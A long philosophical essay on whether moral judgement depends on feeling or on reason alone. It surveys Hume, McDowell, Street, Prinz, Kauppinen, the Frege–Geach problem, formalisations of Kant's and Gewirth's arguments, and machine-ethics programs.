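1. If a man wants one thing only for the sake of a second, we can ask why he wants the second.
2. The answers can't go on for ever.
3. So he wants at least one thing for its own sake.
4. Reasoning can show him how to get what he wants, but not what to want for its own sake.
5. So what he wants for its own sake depends on his feelings.

Hume added that people also value virtue for its own sake, so virtue must appeal to some feeling. He thought reason still had a role in morals, because often only careful reasoning can establish whether a law or custom does more good than harm. But someone indifferent to human happiness would be just as indifferent to what promotes it.

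The first three steps look sound, but the fourth assumes what a rationalist denies. Proofs also have to stop somewhere, for instance at the claim that nothing can be both blue and yellow all over, and few people conclude that it rests on a feeling. A rationalist can say that the man simply sees that pain is worth avoiding, just as he sees that nothing can be both colours all over.

The fifth step has the same weakness as the argument from motivation. Any agent with preferences has some that it can't justify by citing others. The agent with reversed preferences could answer Hume's questions too. It would say that it exercises to ruin its knees, and that it wants ruined knees because they hurt. If asked why it likes pain, it could give no further reason. The regress shows that such a chain of answers must end somewhere, but not that it must end in a feeling, or in pleasure.

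Derek Parfit thought that the man does have a reason to hate pain, which is what pain is like. In *On What Matters* (2011) he imagined someone who knows he will later be in agony and has thought carefully about all the facts, but has no desire to avoid the agony and no other desire that it would frustrate. If all reasons come from desires, this person has no reason to avoid the agony. Parfit found this incredible. In an earlier book he had described a man who cares about his pains normally, except for those on future Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. He therefore chooses agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. By Hume's standards this man needn't be making any mistake.

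Critics replied that being in agony partly means desperately wanting a sensation to stop, so the man will have that desire when Tuesday comes, and a theory that bases reasons on desires can take it into account. The philosopher Sharon Street went further in 2009, arguing that readers picture someone who will regret his choice instead of the man described. In her view, they would be less sure that he was making a mistake if they imagined a life in which he was consistently untroubled.

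Parfit's example seems to count against tying reasons to present desires, but Parfit was a rationalist. Agony might give people reasons because of how it feels, even though anyone who can reason can recognise those reasons. If so, feeling would be part of what makes burning a child wrong, but the judge would not need to have feelings.

### Values and colours

Hume compared vice and virtue to sounds, colours, heat and cold, which scientists of his day located in the mind of the perceiver. Philosophers call these secondary qualities, meaning qualities that things have because of the experiences they tend to cause. Hume took the comparison to show that the vice we see in a murder lies in the person who disapproves of it and not in the murder itself. In the 1980s, McDowell and David Wiggins used the same comparison to argue nearly the opposite, that vice can be a real quality of the act.

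*Values and Secondary Qualities* (McDowell, 1985) answers J. L. Mackie, who held that people think they detect values in the world but that there are none to detect. McDowell agrees that people think this, but he compares values to colours. A tomato is red if it looks red to people in suitable light. This definition mentions people's experiences, but the tomato really is red, and it stays red when nobody is looking. Values could likewise be real and still make no sense apart from human responses.

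The comparison between values and colours isn't exact. Paint can make a red door green, and Millgram's *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint* presents an objection based on this fact. If being good just meant causing approval, someone could change an act's value by changing how people respond to it, as a painter changes the colour of a door. But a government that persuades everyone to approve of a massacre hasn't made the massacre good.

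McDowell's answer to this is a distinction he drew when he first compared values to colours, and repeats in *Response to Dan López de Sa* (2006). A thing is red if it causes the right experience, whereas values go with responses that are "not merely elicited but merited". Bullies can get a whole classroom to laugh at a child who hasn't done anything funny. Similarly, the government's propaganda changes how people respond to the massacre, but not which responses the massacre merits.

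It is hard to define "merited" without going in a circle, since the obvious answer is that an act merits disapproval if it is wrong. In *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, McDowell (1988) accepts the circle. He was responding to Simon Blackburn, who held that moral features are either the parents of people's sentiments, because people detect them, or the children, because people project their sentiments onto a world without values. McDowell suggested that they might be siblings, with neither coming first. For example, we can't explain "funny" as whatever makes people want to laugh, because people also laugh from embarrassment. The response has to be amusement, and perhaps amusement just is finding something funny. If so, nobody learns to be amused first and works out what is funny afterwards. Wiggins similarly wanted to treat psychological states and their objects as "equal and reciprocal partners".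 He denied that this makes ethics a matter of stipulation. In a passage quoted in *Wiggins on Ethical Objectivity and 'Des Cannibales'*, he points out that even if people invented morality, it doesn't follow that every invented code is as good as every other.

McDowell writes that if a person is blind to the values around her, they make no difference to her desires, and no amount of reflection would help her. The values still exist, just as red still exists when some people can't see it. A camera can detect red because engineers have calibrated it against what people with normal vision see. Engineers could calibrate a machine against people's disapproval in the same way, but it would then detect the responses that acts elicit, and during the propaganda campaign it would report that the massacre was fine. To detect the responses that acts merit, it would have to weigh reasons for and against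 those responses. McDowell thinks that people can do this only from within an ethical sensibility. He assumes that this sensibility involves emotion, but its role in his account is largely to respond to reasons, so the account doesn't clearly exclude a machine that does this without feeling anything.

Another question is whose responses count. López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, found two ways to read McDowell. One leaves Mackie unanswered, and the other endangers the reality of values. If goodness depends on whatever responses people happen to have, then the suffering of children would have been good had human beings turned out to enjoy it. McDowell prefers to set the standard by people as they actually are, including whatever capacities they need to recognise values. People who enjoyed the suffering of children would then lack the capacity to see what is valuable. This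 gives the right verdict, but those people could take themselves as the standard and say the same about us.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Human beings have the responses they do partly because of natural selection. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Street used this fact to argue against realists about value, meaning people who think some things are good or bad independently of anyone's evaluative attitudes.

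Nearly everyone thinks that their children's survival matters, that they owe more to their children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Ancestors with the opposite tendencies would have left fewer descendants. Street argued that evolution shaped these beliefs indirectly. It gave our ancestors cruder, instinctive tendencies to experience some behaviour as called for, and people later used language and reflection to build their moral opinions from them.

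A realist has to say how these evolutionary pressures relate to the independent truths about value. If they are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had pushed people towards the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and leaving the boat's course to the wind and the tides. The realist could instead say that they are related because grasping the truth about what matters helped our ancestors. But a simpler explanation is that a parent who feels a strong pull to feed her baby will have more surviving descendants than one who doesn't, whether or not she ought to feed it. Street concluded that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things.

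Critics often object that arguing this way confuses where a belief comes from with whether it is true. Someone who learned the capital of Australia from a drunk in a pub might still be right. Street can accept this, because she concludes that a realist has no good reason to think moral beliefs are true, not that they are false. Her argument also doesn't undermine every belief that evolution helped to produce. Believing there was a cliff ahead helped an ancestor only because there really was a cliff, whereas believing that one ought to feed one's baby was useful even if no independent moral fact made it true.

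The realist can also say that people have corrected their instincts by reasoning, for example when they came to care about strangers. Street replies that they judged each opinion by comparing it with other opinions that evolution had also influenced. This is a good reply if all moral reasoning starts from such opinions, which rationalists deny. Street herself concludes that value depends on attitudes, but an attitude in her sense need not involve much feeling. A consistent agent with no evolutionary history might have values of its own, perhaps the opposite of ours, and Street's theory would give us no grounds for calling it mistaken.

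### How pain seems to the person in it

Hedonists, who think that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and suffering the only thing bad in itself, have an argument that would make feeling necessary. Neil Sinhababu presents a version in *The Epistemic Argument for Hedonism*. He argues that people disagree about morality so widely that most ways of forming moral beliefs must be unreliable, but that attending to one's own experience is reliable. Someone who attends to an experience of lemon yellow can tell that it is bright, and someone who attends to pleasure can tell that it is good. So the belief that pleasure is good survives the doubts about reliability that eliminate most other moral beliefs.

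Sharon Hewitt Rawlette defends a related view in *The Feeling of Value* (2016). She holds that badness is a felt quality. On her view, part of what it is like to be in agony is that the agony ought not to be happening, so people in agony are directly acquainted with a fact about what ought not to happen. Swapping "good" and "bad" in proofs couldn't rule out a definition that connected value with pleasure, and Rawlette thinks experience supplies one.

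If she is right, Hume's theory of ideas suggests that someone who had never suffered could not have the concept of suffering's badness. Hume held that people get every simple idea from a matching impression, so nobody can have an idea of the taste of pineapple without having tasted one. He allowed an exception for someone who has seen every shade of blue but one, who could probably imagine the missing shade by comparing the shades next to it. Someone who has had toothache and burns might likewise form some idea of the pain of a kidney stone, but a machine that has felt nothing has no similar pains to compare.

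People blind from birth use the word "scarlet" correctly and know a good deal about scarlet things. Similarly, a machine could know that people in agony scream, beg for it to stop, and would give up nearly anything to end it. It could infer from what they tell it that agony is bad. On Rawlette's view, it would be relying on other people's acquaintance with badness, as a blind person relies on the sighted for what scarlet looks like. This seems enough for using the word "bad" and reasoning with it, but not for having the concept, if that requires knowing for oneself what the word refers to.

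Pleasure in cruelty is a problem for hedonists. The man who burns the child may enjoy it. If pleasure is good, and anyone who feels it can tell that it is, then his pleasure is good too, and the act is wrong only because the child's agony outweighs it. But many people think his enjoyment makes things worse. Hedonists can reply that enjoying cruelty usually leads to more of it, which is why people condemn the pleasure itself. Sinhababu can add that this condemnation is a moral intuition of the kind he has argued is unreliable.

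Hume doesn't have the same difficulty, since he didn't think every pleasure amounts to moral approval. Good wine and good music both please, but nobody calls the wine harmonious. A person with a fine ear can admit that an enemy has a musical voice. The pleasure of approval comes only from considering a character "in general, without reference to our particular interest". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought people correct their first reactions by taking up a common point of view, from which they sympathise with everyone whom a person's character affects. From that point of view, the child's pain counts fully, and the man's enjoyment isn't approval. People need this correction because they would constantly contradict one another in conversation if they judged only from their own positions.

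Street had anticipated the appeal to pain. If "pain" means only a sensation, there could be creatures who felt it and didn't mind, and the belief that it is bad would be one more opinion that natural selection explains. If "pain" means a sensation together with an inclination to avoid it, then its badness depends on an attitude, as she had claimed. Rawlette would object that people want pain to stop because it feels bad, an objection that Armstrong's account of pain also faced. Introspection doesn't seem to settle this, since someone in agony has the feeling and the wish for it to stop at the same time.

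### Prinz's emotional construction

In *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), Jesse Prinz argued that emotions are part of moral judgement. On his theory, to think an act wrong is to have a sentiment of disapproval towards it. A sentiment is a lasting disposition to feel various emotions. A person who disapproves of theft tends to feel anger, contempt or disgust when other people steal, and guilt or shame if she steals. Prinz supported this theory partly with experiments on emotion and studies of psychopaths.

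Prinz also had a more philosophical argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism* quotes. He asked what immoral acts such as lying, hoarding, polluting, insulting and killing have in common except that people disapprove of them. If nothing else unites them, wrongness probably consists in that disapproval. An opponent could reply that the acts do have something else in common, for instance that each one harms or disrespects somebody. The supplement points out that such a feature might only be what makes the acts wrong, and wrongness itself could still be a matter of how people respond to that feature.

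Rationalists may find the argument weaker than it looks, because the members of many legitimate categories are just as varied. Corkscrews, ladders and spreadsheets share no physical property that makes them tools. They are tools because people use them to do things, and one can recognise a use without feeling anything. Similarly, acts might be wrong because people couldn't reasonably accept a rule that permitted them.

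The theory also has to account for calm judgements. Someone filling in a questionnaire can agree that tax fraud is wrong while thinking about lunch. Prinz answers that the sentiment is a disposition, which a person can have without feeling anything at the time, just as a mother loves her son while she is doing her accounts. This is plausible, but it reduces the role of feeling. The questionnaire answer is a moral judgement only because of how the respondent would feel on other occasions.

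On Prinz's theory, a purely logical machine could never make a moral judgement, because it has no disposition to feel anything. He says much the same of the amoralist. A psychopath who calls murder wrong is paying lip service to other people's values, much as an unrepentant criminal does in court. Externalists will object that Prinz has merely ruled out the amoralist by definition, and to that extent they have a point. His definition needs independent evidence that people without the emotions judge differently.

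Prinz also accepts that an act is wrong relative to those who disapprove of it, a consequence many readers won't accept. If a whole society enjoyed burning children and none of its members disapproved, the burnings would be wrong relative to us but not to them. Prinz can still sincerely condemn that society, but he can't say that its members have missed something.

### Kauppinen's emotional appearances

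Kauppinen thinks emotions can justify moral beliefs in the way that perceptions justify beliefs about tables, although moral beliefs don't consist of emotions. He begins with an optical illusion in which two squares of a chequerboard are exactly the same grey, but one looks much lighter, even to people who know they match. How things appear is therefore different from what people believe, though appearances arise involuntarily and incline people to believe them. Kauppinen thinks that if something appears to be so, people have some justification for believing it unless they have good reason to doubt the appearance.

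Kauppinen defines intuitions as appearances that come from merely thinking about a claim. For example, a utilitarian may believe that torture is justified in some extreme case and find that it still seems wrong. Kauppinen thinks that giving money to beggars does more harm than good, but when he passes a weather-worn man in the rain, it sometimes seems to him that he ought to give this time, and he feels a pull to do it. By contrast, the intuition that nothing can be blue and yellow all over doesn't move anyone to act. He concludes that such moral intuitions are emotions. When someone grieves for a grandfather, the grief itself presents the death as a loss. Kauppinen compares someone who knows that the death is a loss but feels nothing to a colour-blind person who knows that a tomato is red.

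Not every emotion is moral. Kauppinen gets annoyed with people who drive slowly in good weather, but he doesn't expect everybody else to be. If another driver cuts in front of him, his anger is moral because he expects others to share it, and he is disposed to blame them if they don't.

Calm intuitions are a problem here too. Some are what Hume called calm passions, which still present an act as wrong. Others are no longer intuitions. In one thought experiment, someone can stop a runaway trolley from killing five people by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge. Kauppinen says that after reading about it 468 times he may feel nothing, in which case he no longer has the intuition that pushing the man is wrong. He is only inclined to think so, because of the same sentiment that used to produce the feeling.

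A more worrying objection is that emotions are unreliable evidence of right and wrong. Mood, prejudice and the wording of a case all influence them, and the man at the stove may feel delight. Kauppinen agrees that we should doubt such feelings, and he recommends responding from Hume's common point of view, with the facts right and one's own interests set aside. The man couldn't stay delighted if he did this, since he would have to take up the child's position as well as his own. But most of that preparation is reasoning and imagination, and a rationalist will suspect that these, rather than the feeling, justify the judgement. Kauppinen answers that people still have to respond once they have prepared. He quotes an interview in which the philosopher Thomas Scanlon thinks about assisted suicide by picturing himself dying in pain on a battlefield. Scanlon says he would be "pretty angry" if a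 medic refused him morphine because God forbids it, and he feels similarly indignant when the state forbids people to help.

How much this excludes a machine depends on the version of the theory. In the bolder version, wrongness is like being disgusting or funny, and nothing can seem wrong to someone who lacks the emotional response. They can still infer that an act is wrong, just as a person with no sense of humour can believe on good authority that *The Simpsons* is amusing. In the modest version, only some moral intuitions are emotions, and Kauppinen suspects that intuitions about general principles are the most likely to be purely intellectual. If so, a machine could grasp the principle that one shouldn't cause needless suffering, but this particular burn would never seem wrong to it.

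### Feelings inside an "if"

Peter Geach, who analysed "good" as short for "a good X", also raised the best-known logical objection to theories that explain moral words by feelings. He credited the underlying point to the logician Gottlob Frege, so philosophers call it the Frege–Geach problem. His example was about a cat:

1. Tormenting the cat is bad.
2. If tormenting the cat is bad, getting your little brother to torment the cat is bad.
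3. So getting your little brother to torment the cat is bad.

The argument is plainly valid. But suppose "bad" gets its meaning from the disapproval a speaker expresses by using it. Someone who asserts the first line expresses disapproval of tormenting the cat. Someone who asserts the second line doesn't, since even a person who saw nothing wrong with tormenting cats could accept it. "Tormenting the cat is bad" would then mean one thing in the first line and another inside the "if", so the argument would equivocate, like one that used "bank" to mean a riverbank in one line and a savings bank in the next.

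The problem is worst for expressivists, who explain the meaning of moral words by the attitudes they express. It doesn't affect every sentimentalist. Hume's claim about what causes moral judgements could be true whatever "bad" means. Kauppinen treats moral beliefs as ordinary descriptive beliefs, which can occur inside an "if" like any others. Prinz also thinks that moral judgements can be true, so he can give the sentence the same truth conditions in both places, but he then has to explain what happens to the sentiment when nobody is disapproving of anything.

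Blackburn, an expressivist, answered it in *Spreading the Word* (1984) by treating the second line as an attitude towards combinations of attitudes. To accept it is to disapprove of anyone who disapproves of tormenting the cat but not of getting a little brother to do it. Someone who accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion therefore has a combination of attitudes that he disapproves of. Critics replied that such a person contradicts himself, whereas on Blackburn's account he has only a moral failing, like a man who disapproves of hypocrites and is one himself.

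Blackburn also wanted to explain how people expressing attitudes can properly speak of moral truth. McDowell described this as earning the right to the word "truth". On Blackburn's account, people criticise one another's sensibilities, for inconsistency among other things, and a moral remark counts as true if the sensibility behind it stands up to criticism. McDowell agreed that moral truth has to be earned, but he thought people could earn it by giving reasons in moral terms, without first describing a world that contains only feelings.

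The word "not" causes expressivists trouble as well. There are three different things that Anna might fail to condemn or might condemn:

| What Anna thinks | The matching attitude |
|---|---|
| She doesn't think that lying is wrong | She doesn't disapprove of lying |
| She thinks that not lying is wrong | She disapproves of not lying |
| She thinks that lying is not wrong | ? |

The sentence "Anna disapproves of lying" has only two places for a "not". Anna may not disapprove of lying, or she may disapprove of not lying, but neither is the same as thinking that lying is not wrong. Saying that Anna tolerates lying gives this third attitude a name, but doesn't explain why tolerating something is inconsistent with disapproving of it. H. H. Price's observation that being against something is equivalent to being for its absence doesn't help, since it concerns disapproval of not lying.

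Mark Schroeder's *Being For* (2008) supplied the missing place for "not". It analysed thinking that lying is wrong as being for blaming people for lying. Anna's third thought is then being for not blaming people for lying, which conflicts with the first attitude just as intending not to go out conflicts with intending to. This handles Geach's argument too. But an "if" clause can contain both moral and descriptive sentences, so Schroeder had to extend the analysis to ordinary descriptive beliefs, such as the belief that grass is green. He worked out how an expressivist might do this and concluded that the resulting view had too many drawbacks and that expressivism is probably false.

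## Attempts to derive morality from reason alone

Immanuel Kant, the best-known moral rationalist, held that anyone who can reason about what to do can work out their duties, whatever they want. In the twentieth century, Alan Gewirth tried to prove a moral principle solely from the fact that people act for purposes. Logicians have since turned both arguments into formal proofs, which makes it easier to see what each assumes.

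### Kant's universal-law test

In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant proposed a test for maxims, the principles on which people act. A maxim mentions both an action and a purpose, as in "I will save money in order to buy a boat". Kant's rule is to act only on a maxim that you could will everybody to follow. It resembles the Golden Rule, but Olson (2026) explains in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* that you must be able to imagine, without contradiction, a world in which everyone acts as you do, whether or not you would like it.

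One of Kant's examples is a man who needs money and thinks of borrowing it with a promise to repay that he doesn't intend to keep. He can run the test like this:

1. He states his maxim: "I will make a false promise to repay in order to get money."
2. He imagines a world in which everyone who needs money makes false promises to repay.
3. He imagines acting on his own maxim in that world.
4. He looks for a contradiction. Nobody there would believe a promise to repay, so a false promise wouldn't get him any money.
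5. He can't consistently will both his maxim and the universal law, so he may not make the promise.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction this is. On the logical reading, promising wouldn't exist in that world, so the man can't imagine making a promise there. This reading doesn't easily explain why murder is wrong, because people could still commit murder in a world full of murderers. On the teleological reading, the conflict is with purposes that all rational beings supposedly have, such as happiness, but defenders of this reading must first assume those purposes. Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard defend a practical reading, on which the action would no longer achieve its purpose in that world. This explains why some murders are wrong. For example, a woman who kills a rival for a job would be willing a world in which other candidates kill her.

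The test has more difficulty with the man at the stove. Suppose his maxim is to burn children in order to enjoy their screams. If everyone with that taste did the same, he could still burn a child and enjoy the screams, so his action would achieve its purpose. A Kantian can reply that the man was once a child and needed people not to burn him, but the man might be willing for the law to start only now that he is an adult.

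The second version of Kant's principle forbids treating people merely as means, which plainly rules out the burning. Bentzen and Lindner (2018) programmed it in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, interpreting it in terms of how actions causally affect people. But a programmer who enters this version has directly given the machine the premise that people matter, which the first version was supposed to show, even though Kant thought the two expressed the same law.

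### What a computer would need to run the test

The philosopher Thomas Powers considered three ways for a computer to apply Kant's test. In the simplest, which he called "mere consistency" in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006), the computer deduces what to do directly from the facts. He warned in *Deontological Machine Ethics* that a consistency test might be vacuous, because it might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims, such as opening a door while keeping it shut. "Everyone who needs money makes false promises" isn't contradictory in that way, and the problem with it appears only when one knows how lenders behave.

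On the second view, the computer therefore needs common sense and a logic that lets it withdraw conclusions. In ordinary logic, whatever follows from some premises still follows when one adds more. But when people reason about promises, they conclude that a lender will believe a borrower, and change their minds when they hear that the borrower is a notorious liar. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic. Powers's third view compares moral thinking to the way people revise their beliefs to make them fit together. If a new maxim has to fit with those the machine has already accepted, a machine that began with bad maxims might reject a good one.

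Olson's formal version of the test shows what common sense it takes to condemn a single lie. Karli wants money to travel, and is considering a false promise to her friend Jan. Olson's logic needs three background facts:

- Somebody else also wants money to travel.
- Promising to repay gets people the money only if the lender believes the promise.
- Lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

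None of these mentions good or bad. The logic also contains rules about willing. Someone who wills something doesn't will its opposite, and someone who acts for a purpose sees the action as a way to achieve it. By willing both her maxim and the universal law, Karli wills both that her false promise will get her the money and that it won't, so the logic classes her maxim as impermissible. It permits a surgeon to cut open a willing patient to save his life, because that would still work if everyone did it. A machine with only the rule "do not harm" would forbid the operation.

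The third fact is too strong, however, because real lenders go on trusting people even though some borrowers cheat. In Olson's logic, acting on Karli's maxim entails that she makes a false promise, and by the third fact this one lie stops every lender believing anyone. She therefore contradicts herself even if her maxim isn't made a universal law, so the step that was meant to supply the morality isn't needed. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional failures, and plans to add words such as "few" and "most" to the logic. If lenders believed promises as long as most borrowers were honest, their trust would survive one lie but not universal lying, which is what Kant had in mind.

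Another of Olson's proofs concerns a person who never helps anyone, in order to have more leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so under the universal law nobody would help anybody. But human beings need help to stay alive, at least as infants, and only the living can will anything. This person therefore wills both to be alive and not to be alive. The proof depends on humans needing help, so a machine that could maintain itself might will a world without help and not contradict itself.

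People also have to write the maxims the machine tests. "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is a true description of a murder, and the murder might pass the test under that description. Olson grants that choosing the right description probably takes moral judgement. Even with a good description, the machine still has one moral premise, the test itself. Someone could program it to permit the maxims that fail. Kant would say that whoever does this has stopped reasoning about what to do, but a person can knowingly make an exception for himself and see no mistake in it.

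### Respect for the law

Kant thought that a feeling he called "respect" moves people to obey the moral law. He considered it unlike any other feeling because reason produces it by itself, whereas most feelings come from the way things affect us, as hunger comes from an empty stomach. When a man sees that the moral law forbids his lie, he feels humbled because his own wishes no longer seem to decide the matter. So Kant thought the moral judgement causes the feeling, whereas Hume thought the judgement came from the feeling.

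In his *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant added that a being without a sensory nature couldn't feel respect for the moral law, since it would have no contrary desires for the law to overcome. It would simply do what was right. A purely logical machine has no contrary desires either, but it may lack a will, and without one it has no maxims to test. Sanwoolu, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that engineers could still use Kant's test to choose rules for an AI, even if the AI isn't a moral agent in Kant's sense.

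### Gewirth's argument from action

Gewirth tried to start with less than Kant did. He didn't assume that anyone cares about universal laws. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he began with any agent at all and argued that by acting she commits herself to respecting other people's rights. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the argument, which runs roughly like this:

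1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I hold that this purpose is good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. So I must hold that my freedom and well-being are necessary goods.
5. So I must hold that other people ought not to interfere with them, which means that I claim a right to them.
6. My reason for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
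7. So I must accept that every agent has the same right.

"Good" in the second step means only "worth achieving" by whatever standard the agent uses. A burglar thinks burglary is good in this sense, since he chooses to do it. Freedom means controlling what one does by one's own unforced choice. Well-being covers life, health and food, as well as education and safety from theft and broken promises.

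Gewirth claimed that every agent must accept, from her own point of view, that agents have rights, or contradict herself. His argument starts with a non-moral evaluation rather than with facts about agents, from which Hume's Law forbids deriving rights.

This argument doesn't require anyone to feel anything. The man at the stove violates the child's rights because he injures and overpowers her, and her pain counts against him to the extent that it damages her ability to act. Many people would say that this leaves out the main reason burning her is wrong, which is that it hurts. The argument also makes it hard to explain why it is wrong to burn an animal that suffers but never plans anything.

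Deryck Beyleveld, who wrote a book defending the argument, admits in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* (2012) that philosophers have greeted it with "widespread scepticism". Some computer scientists have been more hopeful. In 2014, András Kornai proposed that Gewirth's principle could keep a very capable AI safe, because an AI that recognised both itself and human beings as agents would have to respect human rights or contradict itself.

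### Gewirth's proof in Isabelle/HOL

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) encoded the argument in Isabelle/HOL for *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*. Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant, a program that checks whether each line of a proof follows from earlier lines, so the person writing the proof has to state every premise. In a later paper, *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), they report that an ordinary laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second. They say they weren't trying to defend Gewirth.

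They also used a model finder, a program that looks for a small imaginary situation in which all the premises are true. It found one with a single individual and two possible worlds, so the premises don't contradict one another. Neither check shows that the premises are true. Isabelle treats "Good" as an arbitrary name, and the proof would still be valid if "Bad" replaced it.

Gewirth's own premises weren't enough. In the notes to their code, *Theory GewirthArgument*, they mark what they had to add, including these premises:

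- Whoever is an agent is essentially an agent. This lets agents recognise one another as agents.
- If something is possible, then it ought to be the case on the condition that it is necessarily good for some agent.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible. They call this "ought implies ought to can".
- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs exactly when it can't come about.

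The proof uses the last premise to get from "my freedom and well-being ought to be possible" to "nobody ought to interfere with them". Read literally, this premise implies that somebody is interfering whenever illness makes a person's well-being impossible. The second premise is even more important because it contains most of what Gewirth's critics dispute.

### From need to right, and from mine to everyone's

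A chess player who needs her queen to win will do what she can to stop her opponent from capturing it. But she doesn't think that he ought not to capture it, or that she has a right to keep it. An agent might think of her freedom in the same way. She needs it and will fight anyone who tries to take it, but she doesn't think they do wrong by trying.

Gewirth answered that an agent who claims no right to her freedom must find it acceptable for others to take it away, which she can't do if she regards it as indispensable. But "I can't accept this" may mean that she will resist it or that nobody ought to do it, and the argument needs the second meaning. Nobody can give up acting altogether the way the chess player can give up chess, which makes the agent's need more pressing but doesn't obviously turn it into a claim on other people. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that rights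 exist only where a society has rules that create them, so an agent can need freedom without having any concept of a right to it.

In the Isabelle proof, the premise about necessary goods makes this step. *Theory GewirthArgument* describes it as the weakest premise that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had come up with so far. Under this premise, my freedom ought to exist, but the "ought" isn't tied to anyone in particular, so it takes few further steps to conclude that nobody ought to prevent my freedom. A thoroughgoing egoist would accept only that he ought to protect his own freedom, which implies nothing about what other people ought to do.

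Gewirth thought that if the egoist claims a right, he must grant the same right to everybody, because his only ground for claiming it is that he is an agent, and so are they. The egoist can reply that his ground was that the freedom in question is his own. Consistency then requires him to admit that others have just as good a reason to protect their freedom. But he can admit this and still interfere with it, just as a chess player can agree that her opponent ought to guard his queen and still take it if she can.

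Fuenmayor and Benzmüller confirm Gewirth's claim that the last step of his argument, from "I" to "every agent", is pure logic, but only because the premise they added already covers every agent. Under this premise, whatever is necessarily good for anyone ought to be the case, so an egoist who accepts it has conceded the point before the last step. To resist the argument, he would have to reject the premise.

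The words "I hold it good" also require an agent that values things, but the agent doesn't have to feel anything. A theorem prover has no purposes, so it can check Gewirth's argument without being committed to the conclusion. But a consistent preference ranking seems to be enough for an agent to hold a purpose good, because Gewirth sometimes explained this as being motivated to achieve the purpose. Even the agent with reversed preferences could take the first three steps, since it needs freedom to pursue agony. If the later steps worked, a machine could reach morality without feeling, but they seem to need a premise that the egoist can reject.

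### Programs that reason from moral rules

Most programmers who want a machine to reason about right and wrong give it a first principle rather than trying to prove one. In 2006 the logician Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues described a hospital with two robots. One looks after a patient on life support whose organs could save five other people, and the other looks after a patient who needs an expensive painkiller. An automatic prover works out what each robot may do under a given moral code, but people wrote the codes and decided which outcomes were terrible. Under a harsh utilitarian code, for example, the first robot should switch off the life support.

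Fuenmayor and Benzmüller think systems like this handle broken rules badly. Suppose the man at the stove ought not to burn the child, but if he does burn her, he ought to treat the burn. Some deontic logics produce contradictions or absurd instructions once he has broken the first rule. This would be dangerous in a hospital robot, which has to respond correctly after something has gone wrong.

In 2017, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Bringsjord automated the doctrine of double effect, a set of conditions under which people may cause harm as a side effect of doing good. The act must not be forbidden in itself, the good must outweigh the harm, and the agent must neither intend the harm nor use it to bring about the good. The doctrine is much subtler than "do not harm", but people still have to supply it to the program, along with the list of forbidden acts and numbers for how good or bad each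 effect is.

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, had a program learn from examples whether a nurse should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to persuade the patient. The Andersons started from three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to benefit the patient and to avoid harm. They scored each option on each duty from −2 to +2 and gave the program ethicists' verdicts on a few cases. From these, the program inferred that the nurse should try again only if the patient's decision wasn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or forgo a great benefit.

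Nobody had written that rule down beforehand, but the program found it by fitting the ethicists' verdicts, and opposite verdicts would have led to a different rule. The Andersons' later program GenEth (2014) uses the same approach for dilemmas of any kind. In 2019 they described a robot for old people's homes that uses such a principle to choose between tasks such as reminding someone to take medicine and recharging its battery.

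Hooker and Kim (2018) object in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* that a system built on intuitions has to deal with intuitions that conflict. They derive their principles from conditions that an agent's reasons must meet to be coherent. This is close to Kant, and so is Olson's logic, the most recent of these systems. Neither needs a list of forbidden acts. They replace it with a single general premise, that one may not act on reasons that fail a test of consistency, which is easier to defend but still comes from people. (Whether any of these programs makes a moral judgement, or only works out its authors' judgements, is a separate question.)

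### Yudkowsky, Dai and Pigliucci on logic

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, thinks that morality is logical in a different sense. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci discusses Yudkowsky's essay *By Which It May Be Judged* in a blog post, *LessWrong on morality and logic* (2013). In one of Yudkowsky's examples, three people come across a pie at the same moment. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks they should each get a third, and Xannon thinks they should take everyone's idea of fairness into account. For Yudkowsky, "fair" refers to the procedure of dividing the pie equally, and Zaire can't change the result by wanting more.

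He then asks what physical change to the universe would make it right to slaughter babies, and can't think of any. Even if someone found a stone tablet with the moral law on it and carved in a new commandment, he argues, slaughtering babies would still be wrong. He says a claim is a matter of logic when we can't imagine a world in which it is false. He concludes that moral judgement is "logic all the way down".

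The example supports a weaker claim than this. Yudkowsky himself imagines a function that ranks turning everything into paperclips as the best action, and its results don't depend on any tablet either. People may be unable to imagine a world where killing babies is right because they use "right" to mean one particular function, and they apply that function to every world they imagine. A machine can use logic to work out what each function returns, but not to decide which one to follow.

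Wei Dai wrote *Morality Isn't Logical* in reply. Dai pointed out that moral arguments lack any method of proof, and complained that Yudkowsky's claim might amount to very little. If it means only that a person's moral thinking follows some algorithm, which one could study logically, then literary criticism is logical too. Dai also doubted that a person would reach the same conclusions if they heard the same moral arguments in a different order or mood. A commenter under the post, who appears to be Yudkowsky, conceded that his actual moral arguments appeal to reasons he hopes other people share, and aren't derivations from axioms. But he thinks a precise description of those reasons exists.

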